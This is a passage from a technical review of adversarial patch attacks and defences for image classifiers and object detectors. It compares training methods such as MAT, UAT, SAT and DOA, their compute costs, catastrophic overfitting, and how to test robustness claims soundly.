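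The reverse result is weaker evidence. Metzen and colleagues ran Patch-RS on their models, found that MAT remained the most robust, and concluded that its advantage does not come from masked gradients. But Patch-RS was generally the weaker attack in these tests, so it could have missed weaknesses in MAT. It left the ordinary adversarially trained model with an accuracy of 22.9%, compared with 6% for the best gradient attack. Patch-RS would still have exposed the UAT model's misleading score, since it reduced that model's accuracy to 27%, compared with 41% for gradient attacks that started from random pixels. Gradient attacks that started from real images did far more damage to the UAT model, so its gradients were usable and the misleading score probably came from overfitting.

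Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masked gradients:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many steps.
- Random guessing finds harmful inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.

For patches, the last two signs mean that accuracy should fall as the patch grows, and reach zero when the patch can cover the whole image. These signs are not proof, because Rao and colleagues saw a slight drop in robust error on traffic signs when they enlarged the patch to 11×11 pixels, on a model with no defence at all. They suspect a patch of this size had too little room to move, since they did not allow it to cover the centre of the image.

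### Hidden objects and false objects

A search for patches that hide objects may miss patches that cause false detections, so Metzen and colleagues optimize patches against their traffic-light detectors with three different losses. The first is the full training loss. The second omits the part for objectness, the detector's estimate that a box contains any object. The third ignores false detections, so the attack gains only by hiding real traffic lights. Each search takes 4,000 steps, and they again vary the step size, the starting point and the filter.

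Hiding attacks substantially reduced recall only on the undefended detector, and only with suitable settings. Low-pass patches barely changed recall, but they lowered mAP the most on most defended detectors by causing false detections. The UAT detector's recall fell only from 0.47 to 0.45 while its mAP fell from 0.41 to 0.26, so a tester who looked only at recall would have judged it almost unharmed.

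Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Here a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by 10%, whereas AP50 requires 50%.

### The 2025 benchmark of patch defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 patches from 13 attack methods. Most of the defences locate the patch and cover it before the image reaches the detector. Two use adversarial training to locate patches. SAC trains a separate network to mark them, and Ad-YOLO trains a detector to recognize them as an additional class. None of the 11 defences trains a detector to find objects correctly despite a patch, so the benchmark contains no scores for methods such as MAT or PBCAT.

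Zheng and colleagues provide recent evidence of overfitting. SAC's original network performed badly against AdvCloak, a type of patch it had not been trained on, and the detector's AP50 for persons was only 4.17%. After they retrained the network on their larger collection of patches, which still excluded AdvCloak, AP50 rose to 71.29%. The same retraining raised Ad-YOLO's AP50 only from 18.29% to 22.36%, so more varied patches do not always solve the problem.

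Adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD, which uses a large general-purpose segmentation model to find patches, remained relatively robust. Zheng and colleagues conclude that complex models, random components and reliance on properties common to all patches make a defence harder to bypass.

The part about complexity and randomness deserves some doubt. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the testers could not trace gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they only required the patch to resemble its surroundings. PAD may have held up because its gradients were unavailable, and a gradient-free attack would be a natural next test. For five other defences, including SAC, the testers repeated the adaptive attacks from the papers that introduced them, which Tramèr and colleagues had found are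 often too weak. Randomness is not reliable protection either. Athalye and colleagues defeated randomized defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, in one case reducing accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The supplement also covers patches that imitate a person, which PAD and another defence, NutNet, stopped completely. With Ad-YOLO, the false-person score on the YOLOv3 detector rose from 23.36% to 25.84%, because the defence misclassified the patches as people. A defence that works against hiding attacks may therefore still fail against patches that create false objects.

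Li and colleagues found that defences without adversarial training can fail under strong adaptive attacks, and noted that only a few early works trained on patches. Most evidence on low-compute adversarial training comes from separate papers, each using its own attacks.

### A checklist for robustness results

1. The test should use many more attack steps than training did, and the paper should show what happens when the number of steps rises further. A flat curve up to 100 steps is not enough.
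2. The tester should tune the step size separately for each model and report the worst result, per image for image-specific patches and per patch for universal ones.
3. Some attacks should begin from real images or earlier patches, and the locations should include ones that the model did not see in training.
4. A search without gradients should do no better than the gradient attack.
5. A universal patch needs changing images during optimization.
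6. Detector results should cover both missed and false objects, and state the required overlap.
7. Two training methods are comparable only if they faced equally strong attacks and the paper states the compute that each needed for training.

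## Fewer attack steps and cheaper searches for the patch location

Running fewer attack steps is the simplest way to reduce the compute needed for patch training. If the trainer attacks every image in the batch, a model update with 25 attack steps takes as much compute as 26 ordinary updates. Using five steps reduces that to six ordinary updates, and using one step reduces it to two. A short search can still find strong patches, but only if its steps are large enough or it starts in a good place.

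### How far a few steps can move a pixel

Each signed step moves a pixel by the step size $\alpha$, so $K$ steps move it by at most $K\alpha$, or 0.05 for five steps of 0.01. This is more than enough to reach the limit for faint noise, which might be 8/255, or about 0.03, and a single FGSM step can take every pixel to that limit. A patch pixel, however, may take any value from 0 to 1. If the pixels start at uniformly random values and every step moves a given pixel in the same direction, five steps of 0.01 bring only about 5% of them to 0 or 1, so the finished patch is still mostly the random starting pattern.

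Larger steps remove this limit. With $\alpha = 1/K$, which is 0.2 for five steps, the search can move any pixel from one end of the range to the other. But each step follows a gradient that is reliable only near the current patch. With a single step of size 1, the sign of the gradient at the random starting pixels sets each value to exactly 0 or 1 after clipping, and no later step corrects the signs that are wrong for the new patch.

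A better starting point also helps because the search has less distance to cover. On Tiny ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues found that training with a version of MAT that takes one step from a stored patch gave 45% accuracy under their strongest attack, while training with five steps from random pixels gave 6%.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of steps and the step size together, training classifiers of US traffic signs with 7 steps of 32, 20 steps of 16, 30 steps of 8 or 50 steps of 4, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Each schedule can move a pixel by at least 200 in total, which is more than the permitted change of 127.5. That permitted change covers the whole range if the search starts from mid-grey. The table gives the accuracy in percent on 40 stop signs under an attack that optimizes stickers at fixed places on the sign for 1,000 iterations. The undefended model scored 25%. "Exhaustive"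 and "shortlist" are two ways of choosing the rectangle's location, explained below.

| Rectangle and location search | 7 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×5 pixels, exhaustive | 71 | 85 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| 10×5 pixels, shortlist | 78 | 80.5 | 81 | 81.5 |
| 7×7 pixels, exhaustive | 85 | 79 | 90.5 | 88.5 |
| 7×7 pixels, shortlist | 79.5 | 83 | 84 | 81.5 |

The arithmetic mean accuracy over the four rows was 78.4% with seven steps, 84.5% with 30 and 81.3% with 50. These differences are small, since one stop sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Seven large steps gave most of the protection of 30 smaller ones with about a quarter of the passes, not counting the search for a location. However, the stickers were always in the same places, and the difference might have been larger if the attacker had also chosen the location.

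### One-step training and its collapse

Past work on one-step training concerns faint noise. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM noise could leave a model with no robustness against PGD. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter revived one-step training in *Fast is better than free* by starting FGSM from a random point instead of the clean image. They claimed that this method, which later papers call R-FGSM or fast adversarial training, protects a model as well as training with many PGD steps does.

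*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under strong attacks suddenly drops to almost zero during training. The model still resists the one-step attack, so a trainer who monitors only that attack will not notice. A random start makes the collapse less likely, but it still occurs when training runs for many epochs. According to the paper, fast adversarial training succeeds mainly because the model can keep its robustness when the collapse occurs. The paper proposes a modified version that can run for longer, and also uses it as a warm-up before PGD training, so that the compute-intensive PGD steps are needed only in the later part.

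Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists several, including better starting points for the attack and stronger random noise, but objects that they do not adequately explain why the collapse happens. It proposes its own remedy and reports better results than both one-step and multi-step training, though all of this work is on faint noise.

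Pavlitskaya and colleagues used R-FGSM to train a nuScenes detector for cars and pedestrians with one-step noise limited to 5/255. They did not try one-step training with patches, so the method's failure in their driving experiments is a result about training with noise. Under newly optimized universal noise of the same strength, the detector's mAP was 0.24%, lower than the undefended detector's 0.74%. Training with five steps of noise gave 25.78%. Under a universal patch, the one-step model scored 2.72% and the five-step model 12.83%.

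Pavlitskaya and colleagues attribute the failure to catastrophic overfitting. This is plausible, but they scored only the finished detector and did not report scores under the one-step attack, so their results cannot show a sudden drop during training or a model that resists only its own training attack. Even when noise training works, it is not a dependable substitute for patch training. A car-only nuScenes detector trained with five steps of noise had an average precision of 3.51% under a patch, compared with 6.20% for the undefended detector.

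### Does the collapse happen with patches?

The closest recent evidence comes from sparse attacks, in which the attacker must choose which few pixels to change and can give them any value. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against such attacks and tested them with changes to 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% with 20 attack steps during training and 0.0% with one step.

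Zhong and colleagues trace the collapse to the locations of the changed pixels. With faint noise, a collapsed model typically resists the full-sized step but makes mistakes on smaller steps in the same direction. They checked for this pattern by scaling down the one-step changes against their own collapsed model. Accuracy was 90.4% at full strength, higher than the 77.5% on clean images, and never fell below 69% at the reduced strengths they tried. The pixels that fooled the model were in other locations, so remedies that adjust the size of the change, as several do for faint noise, were ineffective or insufficient.

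Allowing the training attack to change more pixels than the test attack somewhat improved the choice of locations. It also made training unstable, and clean accuracy fell to 32.5% when the training attack could change 120 pixels.

They also give a mathematical reason why training against sparse attacks is unstable. Let $L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)$ be the loss under the best attack on a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the best attacks on two slightly different sets of weights. Under smoothness assumptions about the network, they show that

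$$\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta_2)\rVert\le a\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert+b\,\lVert\delta_1-\delta_2\rVert+c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first term shrinks as the weights get closer together, but the second need not. A tiny update can make a completely different attack the best one, and the training gradient can then jump. The farther apart two permitted attacks can be, the larger the possible jump.

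The same calculation can be done for patches. On CIFAR-10, arithmetic gives a maximum Euclidean distance of 3.5 between two versions of an image with faint noise of up to 8/255. The maximum is 13.9 for two 8×8 patches in the same place, 19.6 for two in separate places, and 26.8 for sparse attacks on 120 pixels, the size used in training. By this measure, patches are much closer to sparse attacks than to faint noise. The inequality only sets an upper limit and does not show that such jumps occur in practice.

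Patches, however, have far fewer possible locations than sparse perturbations. An attacker can choose 20 pixels from a 32×32 image in more than $10^{41}$ ways, whereas an 8×8 patch that must stay off the central 10×10 pixels has only 336 possible positions. If the trainer places patches at random, the model sees all of these positions many times and cannot influence the choice. In one-step sparse training, the gradient selects the pixels, so the model can learn to produce gradients that select harmless ones. A collapse due to bad locations therefore seems less likely with random placement than when a single gradient chooses the location. Random placement still leaves one gradient to determine all the pixel values, which is the other weakness of one-step training.

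More attack steps don't always prevent the collapse either. Zhong and colleagues saw it even with 20 steps, unless they stopped the attack on an image as soon as the model misclassified it. With patches, Rao and colleagues ran all 25 steps and kept the patch with the highest loss, and their models did not collapse.

A change of labels was mainly what stopped the collapse in one-step sparse training. Zhong and colleagues train the model towards softer probabilities, taken from its own earlier predictions or from its prediction on the clean image, instead of giving the true class a probability of 1. They combine this with a loss that balances clean and attacked images, and with random noise on the training data. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 0.0% to 63.0%, and training took 50 minutes. Twenty-step training with the same techniques reached 65.5% in 5 hours and 22 minutes. The balanced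 loss alone gave 2.6%, and soft labels alone gave 29.3%.

These changes add little computation, so they would be worth trying in one-step patch training. Zhong and colleagues tested only scattered pixels and left patches for future work.

### Why five steps failed on Tiny ImageNet and worked on driving data

Two of the main results on short patch searches seem to contradict each other. Both studies trained with five steps per update. Metzen and colleagues' Tiny ImageNet model had 57% accuracy on clean images but 6% under their strongest universal patch, compared with 2% for the undefended model. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' driving detectors kept most of their average precision under a universal patch. The table gives the detectors' scores in percent, averaged over both classes where there are two.

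| Dataset and classes | Undefended, clean | Undefended, with patch | Five-step training, clean | Five-step training, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 74.82 | 13.62 | 66.47 | 52.18 |
| KITTI, cars and pedestrians | 50.93 | 4.36 | 50.86 | 44.18 |
| nuScenes, cars | 73.20 | 6.20 | 74.04 | 61.89 |
| nuScenes, cars and pedestrians | 27.55 | 0.98 | 28.69 | 17.95 |

The experiments differ in the size of the patch, the size of the attack steps and the strength of the test.

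The driving detector has a much easier task than the Tiny ImageNet classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, the patch measures 24×24 pixels, covers 14% of the image and can lie over the object, and the classifier has to pick one of 200 labels for the whole picture. The driving patch measures 71×71 pixels but covers only about 1% of the frame. Most cars and pedestrians remain fully visible, so the detector can still find them if it learns to ignore the patch and the area around it.

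The short search on Tiny ImageNet was also badly limited by its step size. Metzen and colleagues drew the step size at random for each image, and even the largest, 0.1, could change a pixel by at most 0.5 over five steps. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the step size for each pixel, with a drastically raised learning rate, but they do not state its value.

Step size cannot be the whole explanation. On Tiny ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues also tested shared adversarial training (SAT), which optimizes one patch for several images at once, in this case all 128 in the batch. They chose steps of 0.2 so that five steps could reach any pixel value, but SAT also ended at 6%. This is not a clean test of step size, because a patch that has to work on 128 images damages each one less than a patch made for that image alone. Steps of 0.2 are also coarse, and Metzen and colleagues say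 they did not tune the step sizes extensively. Still, the result shows that a search can cover the full range of pixel values and fail to protect the model.

In their tests, Metzen and colleagues tried many attack settings and several kinds of starting point and reported the lowest accuracy. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested the detectors with one set of attack settings, optimizing the patch from random pixels for 100 epochs. On nuScenes, this attack processes about 2.6 million examples (100 epochs over 26,030 training examples), while one attack on Tiny ImageNet uses 160,000 images. But even a long run from one kind of start can miss patches that another start would find, so the detector scores are probably too high.

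The test is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because Metzen and colleagues tested UAT strictly on both a detector and a classifier and still got different results. UAT, which makes a single patch update per model update, raised a traffic-light detector's mAP under attack from 0.09 to 0.26 but reached only 9% accuracy under attack on Tiny ImageNet. This weak patch search thus gave some protection to a detector facing a small patch but almost none to a classifier facing a large one.

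Five steps with a high learning rate probably do protect detectors against small universal patches, but by less than the published scores indicate. There is no comparable evidence that five steps from random pixels are enough for large patches on a classifier. The detector scores also do not cover patches made for a particular scene. Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimized such a patch for 1,000 steps on one example sequence, and the defended detector still found several cars. They nevertheless conclude that their models remain vulnerable to such attacks, and one sequence is too little evidence to show whether they are right.

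### Choosing the location first

The trainer can also use fewer passes to search for the patch location. Wu and colleagues' defense against occlusion attacks (DOA) separates this search from optimizing the pixels. In the exhaustive form of DOA, the trainer tries a grey rectangle at every position before starting PGD.

The cheaper form first makes a shortlist:

1. One forward and backward pass on the clean image gives the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
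2. For each possible position, the trainer adds up the squared gradients inside the rectangle.
3. The trainer keeps the $C$ positions with the largest sums and tries the grey rectangle only there, with one forward pass each.
4. PGD optimizes the pixels at the position where the grey rectangle caused the highest loss.

For 224×224 photographs of faces, $C$ is 30, so the shortlist replaces 961 forward passes with 31, plus one backward pass. If a backward pass to the pixels takes about as much work as a forward pass, then by these counts an update with 50 attack steps needs about an eighth of the computation of an update with the exhaustive search. DOA also saves compute by training briefly, since Wu and colleagues ran it for five epochs on faces, compared with 30 for the ordinary model.

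The shortlist can miss regions that matter greatly when a rectangle covers them, because a squared gradient measures how strongly the model reacts to a small change in a pixel, while a patch replaces the pixel completely. Testing with a grey rectangle is also only an approximation, since the place where grey does the most harm may not be the best place for an optimized patch.

In Wu and colleagues' tests on stop signs, the robustness lost by using the shortlist varied. With 7×7 rectangles and 30 steps, accuracy under the longest sticker attack was 90.5% after training with exhaustive search and 84% after training with the shortlist. With 10×5 rectangles, the two searches were within two percentage points of each other at 30 steps, and the shortlist was better at 7 and 50 steps.

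Against universal patches covering 10% of the image, about the size used in training, the face models were 96% to 98% accurate with both searches and both rectangle shapes. Larger patches produced inconsistent results. At 20% of the image, the exhaustive search gave higher accuracy with the 100×50 rectangle (81.24% versus 57.48%), but the shortlist gave higher accuracy with the 70×70 rectangle (92.19% versus 63.23%). Such reversals suggest that chance or the shape of the rectangle mattered as much as the quality of the search. Rao and colleagues point out that universal patches are a weaker test than patches made for each image.

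Later methods still use gradients to find vulnerable parts of the image. PBCAT, for instance, uses them to choose which regions to attack.

### Moving the patch during the attack

Rao and colleagues optimize the patch's location and pixels together, so the best location can change as the pixels do. The patch starts at a random position outside the centre. After each signed step on the pixels, the search tries shifting the patch by two pixels and runs a forward pass to check whether the loss rises. The full version, used to train AT-FullLO, tries all four directions and takes the best. The random version, used to train AT-RandLO, tries one direction chosen at random. If no shift raises the loss, the patch stays where it is.

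This search also has a limited reach. In 25 steps a patch can travel up to 50 pixels, more than the width of a 32×32 image. In ten steps it can travel only 20, which is too few to connect positions 24 pixels apart along one axis. The pseudocode is also slightly biased towards movement, because it compares the shifted patch's loss after a pixel update with the loss from before that update. Part of the apparent gain from a shift may therefore come from the improved pixels.

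The next table shows robust error in percent under an attack with four-direction location search and 33 restarts. In two columns, the number of steps is fixed at 25. In the other two, each attack is limited to 50 forward passes, which means 50 steps without location search, 25 with one direction and 10 with four.

| Location during training | CIFAR-10, 25 steps | CIFAR-10, 50 forward passes | GTSRB, 25 steps | GTSRB, 50 forward passes |
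|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 85.1 | 76.9 | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| Random, no search | 63.3 | 35.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| One random direction | 62.8 | 62.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Four directions | 45.1 | 56.5 | 10.6 | 23.2 |

At 25 steps, replacing the four-direction search with one random direction made results 17.7 percentage points worse on CIFAR-10 but no worse on the traffic signs of GTSRB. The one-direction search was hardly better than no search on CIFAR-10, while on GTSRB it removed more than a third of the error left by random placement. Rao and colleagues suggest that on traffic signs the location of a patch may matter more than its content. Their models' error on clean CIFAR-10 images was between 8.7% and 10.1%, close to the 9.7% for ordinary training.

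The best use of 50 forward passes depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, doubling the steps from 25 to 50 with random placement lowered the error by 27.6 points, more than any location search did. On GTSRB, the same doubling raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%, and the one-direction search worked best.

The three attacks used equal numbers of forward passes but different amounts of compute. Random placement also used 50 backward passes, while the one-direction search used 25 and the four-direction search used ten. If each backward pass to the pixels counts as one forward pass, the attacks used 100, 75 and 60 units of compute, respectively, which gave random placement an advantage. The conclusion for CIFAR-10 still holds under this count, because the four-direction search with 25 steps used 150 units and left an error of 45.1%, compared with 35.7% for random placement at 100 units. On GTSRB,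 the one-direction search performed better than random placement with 50 steps and used less compute.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues compare the two searches under the same attack. DOA searches for the location once per attack, while a four-direction search adds four forward passes to every step. With 25 steps, that is 100 extra forward passes, compared with about a dozen for DOA's shortlist on small traffic signs, where $C$ is 10.

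*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) avoids these trials. It treats a patch as a sparse change whose pixels form a block, gives every possible position a continuous score, and places the patch where the score is highest. The backward pass that updates the pixels also yields a gradient for the scores, so the location can change without extra forward passes. Small changes in the scores usually leave the same position with the highest score, so the search can get stuck. For scattered pixels, Zhong and Liu therefore draw new random scores when the attack has not succeeded and the chosen locations have stayed the same for three iterations. The score gradient is a linear estimate of the effect of moving the pattern, so for patches with extreme pixel values it may be as unreliable as DOA's shortlist.

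## One shared patch updated alongside the model

If a patch carries over from one batch to the next, it can receive thousands of attack steps while the trainer computes only one per batch. Each search then starts from the last patch instead of from random pixels (a warm start). Universal adversarial training (UAT) keeps a single perturbation for the whole training run. Shared adversarial training (SAT) also uses one perturbation for many images, but starts a new search at every batch. Both methods come from work on faint noise, and both did badly when Metzen and colleagues tried them with large patches.

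### Why the last patch is a good start

Let $J(\theta,\delta)$ be the average loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on images that carry the patch $\delta$. The amount by which $\delta$ falls short of the best patch is

$$G(\theta,\delta)=\max_{\delta'} J(\theta,\delta')-J(\theta,\delta).$$

Suppose that one model update, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, changes the loss on any patch by at most $c$. The best achievable loss can then rise by at most $c$, and the loss on the old patch can fall by at most $c$, so

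$$G(\theta',\delta)\le G(\theta,\delta)+2c.$$

With a small learning rate, $c$ is small, so a patch that was nearly the best before the update is still nearly the best afterwards. The next search only has to improve it slightly.

The inequality also shows how a warm start can fail. If the attack steps recover less than each model update takes away, the shortfall grows from batch to batch. A warm start also carries over any existing shortfall. The patch may get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss, even though a much more harmful patch exists.

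### How UAT works

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, defend classifiers against universal noise, a single pattern $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every image and whose entries may not exceed $\varepsilon$ in size. Training keeps one such pattern and repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws a batch $B$ and adds the current $\delta$ to every image in it.
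2. A forward and backward pass gives the gradient for the weights, and the optimizer updates the model.
3. A second forward and backward pass, on the same images but with the new weights, gives the gradient of the average loss with respect to $\delta$.
4. The trainer moves $\delta$ by one signed step and clips it to the permitted range:

$$\delta\leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big)\Big).$$

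The trainer carries this $\delta$ into the next batch and never resets it. Because the trainer updates the model before the noise, the model always trains on noise last updated on the previous batch. The model therefore never trains on noise fitted to the current images, which suits a defence against universal attacks.

The step size equals the limit, $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ starts at zero, each entry can only be $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $\varepsilon$, and two updates can move it from one end of the range to the other. The noise can therefore change quickly when the model does. Shafahi and colleagues also tried steps proportional to the gradient, but these produced a weaker attack during training and a less robust model. Steps computed by the Adam optimizer worked about as well as signed steps.

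### What UAT costs and how well it resists noise

UAT needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, so Shafahi and colleagues say it takes twice as much compute as ordinary training. They also propose a version that uses less compute by taking both gradients from one backward pass, then updating the weights and the noise together. They describe this version as almost free, and later extended the idea to image-specific attacks as "free" adversarial training (FreeAT).

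The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with noise of up to 8/255. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column shows the number of forward and backward passes relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Clean images | Universal noise | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Image-specific noise, one step | 91.4 | 51.0 | 2 |
| Image-specific noise, seven steps of PGD | 87.3 | 86.1 | 8 |
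| UAT | 93.5 | 91.8 | 2 |
| UAT with a shared backward pass | 93.5 | 86.1 | 1 |

UAT used a quarter as many passes as PGD training and did better on both clean and attacked images. Image-specific training lowers clean accuracy because it prepares the model for a stronger attack than it faces here.

Sharing the backward pass raised the error under attack from 8.2% to 13.9%, although Shafahi and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as slight. The loss was larger on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When AlexNet, an early image classifier, was trained there against noise of up to 10/255, its accuracy under attack was 3.9% after ordinary training, 42.0% after UAT and 28.3% after the shared-pass version. One likely reason for the gap is that the shared pass computes the noise gradient for the old weights, so each noise update is based on a model that has just changed.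 UAT also lowered AlexNet's accuracy on clean images from 56.4% to 49.5%. On a larger network, ResNet-101, UAT raised accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%.

In the attacks they illustrate, the search against the hardened models ran for about 400 steps, far fewer than the 2,500 in the later patch tests. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) nevertheless got similar figures when they independently reproduced UAT in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, writing their own code because the original was not public. Their two CIFAR-10 models were 88.5% and 89.8% accurate under universal noise.

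Benz and colleagues also found that a single universal perturbation does not harm all classes equally. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it lowered the accuracy of every class except "bird". Training on one perturbation therefore gives a model little exposure to effective attacks on some classes. To fix this, they keep one perturbation per class and add to each training image the one for its true label. A single backward pass still updates all the perturbations and the weights, so the number of passes does not grow. Accuracy under attack rose to 93.0% and 94.8%, and in the second case the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. On ten ImageNet classes, the same change raised the accuracy of a large network from 81.3% to 90.4%.

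These tests did not include patches, which add a risk. If each class always appears with its own conspicuous patch, the model might learn to infer the label from the patch. The attack steps work against this, but whether they are enough would need to be tested.

### How SAT shares a perturbation

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, doubted that noise updated once per batch could keep up with the changing weights. Their method, SAT, makes new noise for each batch. The trainer splits a batch of $d$ images into $d/s$ groups of $s$ images, and all images in a group share one perturbation. The group size $s$ is the "sharedness". With groups $H_1,\dots,H_{d/s}$, the training objective for one batch is

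$$\min_\theta\;\; \sigma\,\frac{s}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d/s}\;\max_{\delta_j}\;\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in H_j}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_j),y_i\big)\;+\;(1-\sigma)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the weight of attacked images against clean ones.

With $s=1$, this is ordinary adversarial training. Merging two groups forces them to use the same noise, which can lower the maximum but not raise it. As $s$ grows, the attacked part of the objective therefore falls towards the loss under the best universal perturbation, but never below it on average. SAT thus trains against an attack closer to the real one than image-specific noise is, and the model loses less clean accuracy in learning to resist it. This argument assumes the search comes close to the true maximum for each group.

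The search starts from random noise and takes four PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Mummadi and colleagues cap each image's loss during the search at $-\log 0.2$, the loss when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.2. Without a cap, the search could raise the average loss by making the model extremely wrong on a few images while leaving it correct on the others. Shafahi and colleagues use a similar cap in their test attacks.

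Sharing one patch saves compute compared with running a full universal attack at every batch, but it takes as many passes as ordinary adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues measured 189 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 for both shared and ordinary adversarial training. Benz and colleagues say shared adversarial training (SAT) is 20 times slower than normal training, but with four or five attack steps it should take only five or six times as long.

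### SAT's results against noise

Mummadi and colleagues score a model by the smallest universal noise that makes it misclassify at least 75% of images, so larger values are better. The table gives these values on the 0–255 pixel scale, with clean accuracy in brackets. The trained models shown have similar clean accuracy, and the ImageNet test covers 200 classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, $s=1$ | SAT |
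|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $s=64$ | 14.9 (93.3%) | 38.1 (89.7%) | 44.1 (89.9%) |
| ImageNet subset, $s=32$ | 8.4 (77.6%) | 23.9 (71.8%) | 25.6 (72.7%) |

SAT roughly triples the noise that an attacker needs, but image-specific training already provides most of the gain. On the ImageNet subset, the difference between the two is too small to trust because the test attack had only 20 steps and the scores vary erratically. In one series of models trained with $s=1$, the score fell from 23.9 to 13.9 as the training noise increased, then rose to 20.7.

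SAT had a clearer advantage on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the model labels every pixel. To make the model output a fixed, false scene, the attacker needed universal noise of 19.9 against the original model, 62.5 after adversarial training and 111.7 after SAT. But when the attacker used a different perturbation for each image, noise of 5.9 was enough against SAT, compared with 11 against adversarial training.

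Mummadi and colleagues explain this reversal by noting that image-specific noise can weaken the edges of objects already in the picture, while universal noise can only add new structure because the attacker doesn't know the picture in advance. This distinction should matter less for patches, since even an image-specific patch can't alter anything outside its own area.

### Both methods with patches on Tiny ImageNet

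In the tests by Metzen and colleagues, UAT used one patch for all images and updated it with one step of size 0.01 per batch. SAT restarted its five-step search at every batch, with all 128 images in a single group. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The last row shows meta adversarial training (MAT) with 1,000 stored patches. In all three methods, the patches began as random pixels.

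| Training | Clean | Random start | Start from images | Low-pass patch | Start from earlier patches | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Image-specific patches | 57 | 6 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 6 |
| SAT | 58 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 33 | 6 |
| UAT | 49 | 41 | 9 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| MAT, random start | 58 | 56 | 32 | 26 | 52 | 23 |

(The last column averages each run's worst result, so it can be lower than every other column.)

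SAT had 7% accuracy both against patches started from random pixels and against patches started from image crops, hardly better than the model trained on image-specific patches. Five steps are too few to optimize a patch of this size from random pixels, and SAT starts over with each batch.

UAT's patch accumulates steps, but the model's accuracy was 41% against attacks that started from random pixels and only 9% against those that started from image crops. The training patch also started from random pixels, so an attacker who does the same probably finds patches that the model has learned to resist. Starting from an image crop leads the search to patches that the model was not trained on. Training on a single patch therefore protects the model against patches similar to the versions it went through during training, but not against most others.

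UAT's accuracy fell to 12% under attacks that started from patches found in earlier epochs, which supports the same conclusion. Either the model never learned to resist these patches, or it lost its resistance after the training patch changed.

The starting point made no such difference when Metzen and colleagues trained UAT against universal noise of up to 20/255. Accuracy was 23% whether the attack began from random values or from scaled images. Two such noise patterns can differ by at most 40/255 at any pixel, so different starts still lie close together, whereas patches can differ by the whole brightness range. UAT's good results against noise are therefore weak evidence of how it will do against patches.

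### Was the comparison fair?

The 9% result is sound for the models tested, because a successful attack proves a weakness. But the methods might have done better, because Metzen and colleagues ran UAT and SAT as settings of the code for their own method, MAT, with little tuning of the step sizes.

The objection is stronger for UAT. In the original method, one step covers half of the permitted range. The equivalent step for a patch, whose pixels run from 0 to 1, would be 0.5, which is 50 times the 0.01 used here. At 0.01, a pixel needs 100 updates to cross its range, and the model can adapt as the patch slowly changes. A step of 0.5 might be too coarse to produce a strong patch, but there are many values in between. The noise experiment had a similar problem, because its step was about an eighth of the original size relative to the limit. Under the strongest attack in that experiment, UAT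 was 17% accurate and image-specific training 21%, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had found UAT the better of the two.

SAT's settings follow the original more closely. In Mummadi and colleagues' experiments, the steps together were just long enough to cross the permitted range, as five steps of 0.2 are for a patch. Metzen also co-invented SAT, so it is unlikely to have failed because of unfamiliarity with the method. The group size is more questionable, because sharedness above 64 had brought little further benefit in the CIFAR-10 experiments and smaller groups would have allowed stronger patches.

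The starting point matters for both. UAT and SAT began from random pixels, while the full version of MAT began from training images and reached 53% under its strongest attack. With random starts, MAT reached only 23%. That is the fairer comparison with UAT's 9%, so the choice of start may account for more than half of the apparent gap between the two methods. The remaining 14 points could come from the number of patches, the number of steps or the step size, all of which differ between MAT and UAT.

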